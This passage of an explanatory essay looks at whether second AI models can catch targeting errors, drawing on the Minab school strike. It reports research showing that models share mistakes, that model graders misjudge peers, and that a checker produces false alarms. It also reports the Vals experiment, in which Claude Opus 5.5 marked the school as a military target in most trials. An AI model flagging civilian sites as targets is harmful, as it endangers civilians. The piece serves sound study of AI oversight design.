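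The published accounts list the new tools' features but give no measured results. A useful report would include how many targets the tools flagged, how many of those flags were right and how many wrong records the tools missed. The developers could also run the tools on the Minab record as it stood on 27 February. Passing that test would be reassuring but weak evidence, because the developers built the tools with that case in mind. Running the tools on old records of other buildings would be a fairer test.

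*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. This doesn't count against the new tools in particular, but it is a reason to ask for results before assuming a benefit. According to 72news.ru, some defence officials and experts privately think the chance of another Minab is still high.

### Do several models make the same mistakes?

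A second model could check whether the first is wrong about the depot. This would work very well if the models made unrelated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes are unrelated, using answers from more than 350 models.

In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An army that buys a second leading model from another supplier may therefore gain less than it expects.

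The researchers then used some of the models to grade others. Each grader underrated models that were more accurate than itself. It overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An army that used a second model to measure its summariser's error rate could therefore get a figure that is much too low. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models against answers known to be true.

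*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

The vote may have lost partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. Using disagreement between models to decide when a human should check an answer may be better than voting. The majority got 15.7 percent of the questions wrong, but only 1.6 percent were missed by every model, so at least one model had the right answer in about nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes. Requiring a human check whenever any model disagrees would have caught at least those mistakes, though it would probably also have flagged many questions that the majority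 got right.

Even when every model agrees, the answer can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 older models on more than 12,000 questions, and all of them failed the same 160. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 did. If each model had failed 40 percent of the questions independently, the chance of all 37 failing even one question together would have been practically zero. The official answers to some of the 160 may have been wrong, and anyone who tests a model against an old target database runs the same risk.

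Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because their writers make some wrong answers tempting on purpose, and people fall for the same ones. Models that describe a building in their own words can be wrong in many more ways, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. On the other hand, the models in these tests answered from their own training. Two models that read the same false entry about the depot have a further reason to agree.

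### When does a second model help?

A second model can help most when it gets data the first model didn't have. Suppose that 20 summaries in a batch are wrong, 15 because a database entry is outdated and 5 because the first model misread a document. A second model with the same documents might catch 4 of the 5 misreadings, but it has no data to correct the outdated entries, so 16 errors remain. If it also gets recent pictures and public records and detects 10 of the outdated entries, 6 errors remain. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have proposed a simple version of this, an automated check against public services such as Google Maps that would send anomalies to a person.

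Giving a second model a different task can help even if it uses the same documents. The first model wrote a summary of the depot, and the second could extract the date of every observation or check whether the source supports each sentence. This would reveal that nobody had reported military use for seven years. In the earlier trial, physicians did better with a traffic light based on other models' ratings, which is modest evidence that AI checks can help people.

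New pictures are not enough to verify a target if the AI is given the wrong task. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports an experiment by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals asked several models to find military targets in public satellite pictures of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the base. When told that the pictures were real, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model.

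Vals counted a box that covered the school as marking it, so a large box around the whole base might have counted too. The experiment shows that a model can have up-to-date pictures with visible signs that the school was separate from the base and still mark the school as a target. It was a simulation and isn't evidence that any of these models played a part in the strike. The request presupposed that there were targets to find, and some versions asked for three. A checker should instead be asked to find facts that would disqualify the target. Vals's results don't show whether the same models would then recognise the school.

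For the depot, the staff would give the second model the claim and the location but withhold the first model's conclusion. They would ask it for signs of medical or other civilian use, with a dated picture or passage required for each. If the model returned the health ministry's notice, an officer would open the notice herself, because a model can invent one.

### False alarms and a new layer of reliance

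A wide search for disqualifying facts will also cast doubt on many lawful targets. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 50 errors. An AI checker with new data flags 35 of the wrong targets and 10 percent of the 950 correct ones, or 95. Only 27 percent of its 130 flags are right, but if each takes two hours to investigate, the staff could check them all in 260 hours. That seems little time to spend to find up to 35 wrong targets.

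If it flagged 40 percent of the correct targets, it would raise 415 flags in total, and about 1 in 12 would be right. Checking them would take 830 hours. The staff might also get so used to false alarms that they dismissed the correct flag about the clinic.

The greater danger may come from a checker that works well. Suppose that staff who search for evidence on every target by hand find 30 of the 50 errors in 4,000 hours. With the checker, they investigate only the flagged targets and confirm 28 of the 35 real errors among them. Because they find almost as many errors in a small fraction of the time, a commander would be strongly tempted to end the manual search. But if the two methods missed errors independently, staff using both would find about 41.

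A sensible compromise is to run the checker on every target and have staff use some of the hours saved to review targets it didn't flag. They should pick some of these at random and also review places with little public information, where the checker has the least evidence to use. For example, it could easily fail to recognize that a target is a clinic if the clinic has no website.

Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The new tools make that expectation more reasonable, but they could also make staff less willing to question a record that Maven has not flagged. An AI checker should therefore be able to put a hold on a target but not clear one.

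A green tick beside the depot on the screen would encourage the officer to move on. If the checker found nothing, the screen should instead list what it searched, including the date of the latest picture and whether it covered local-language sources.
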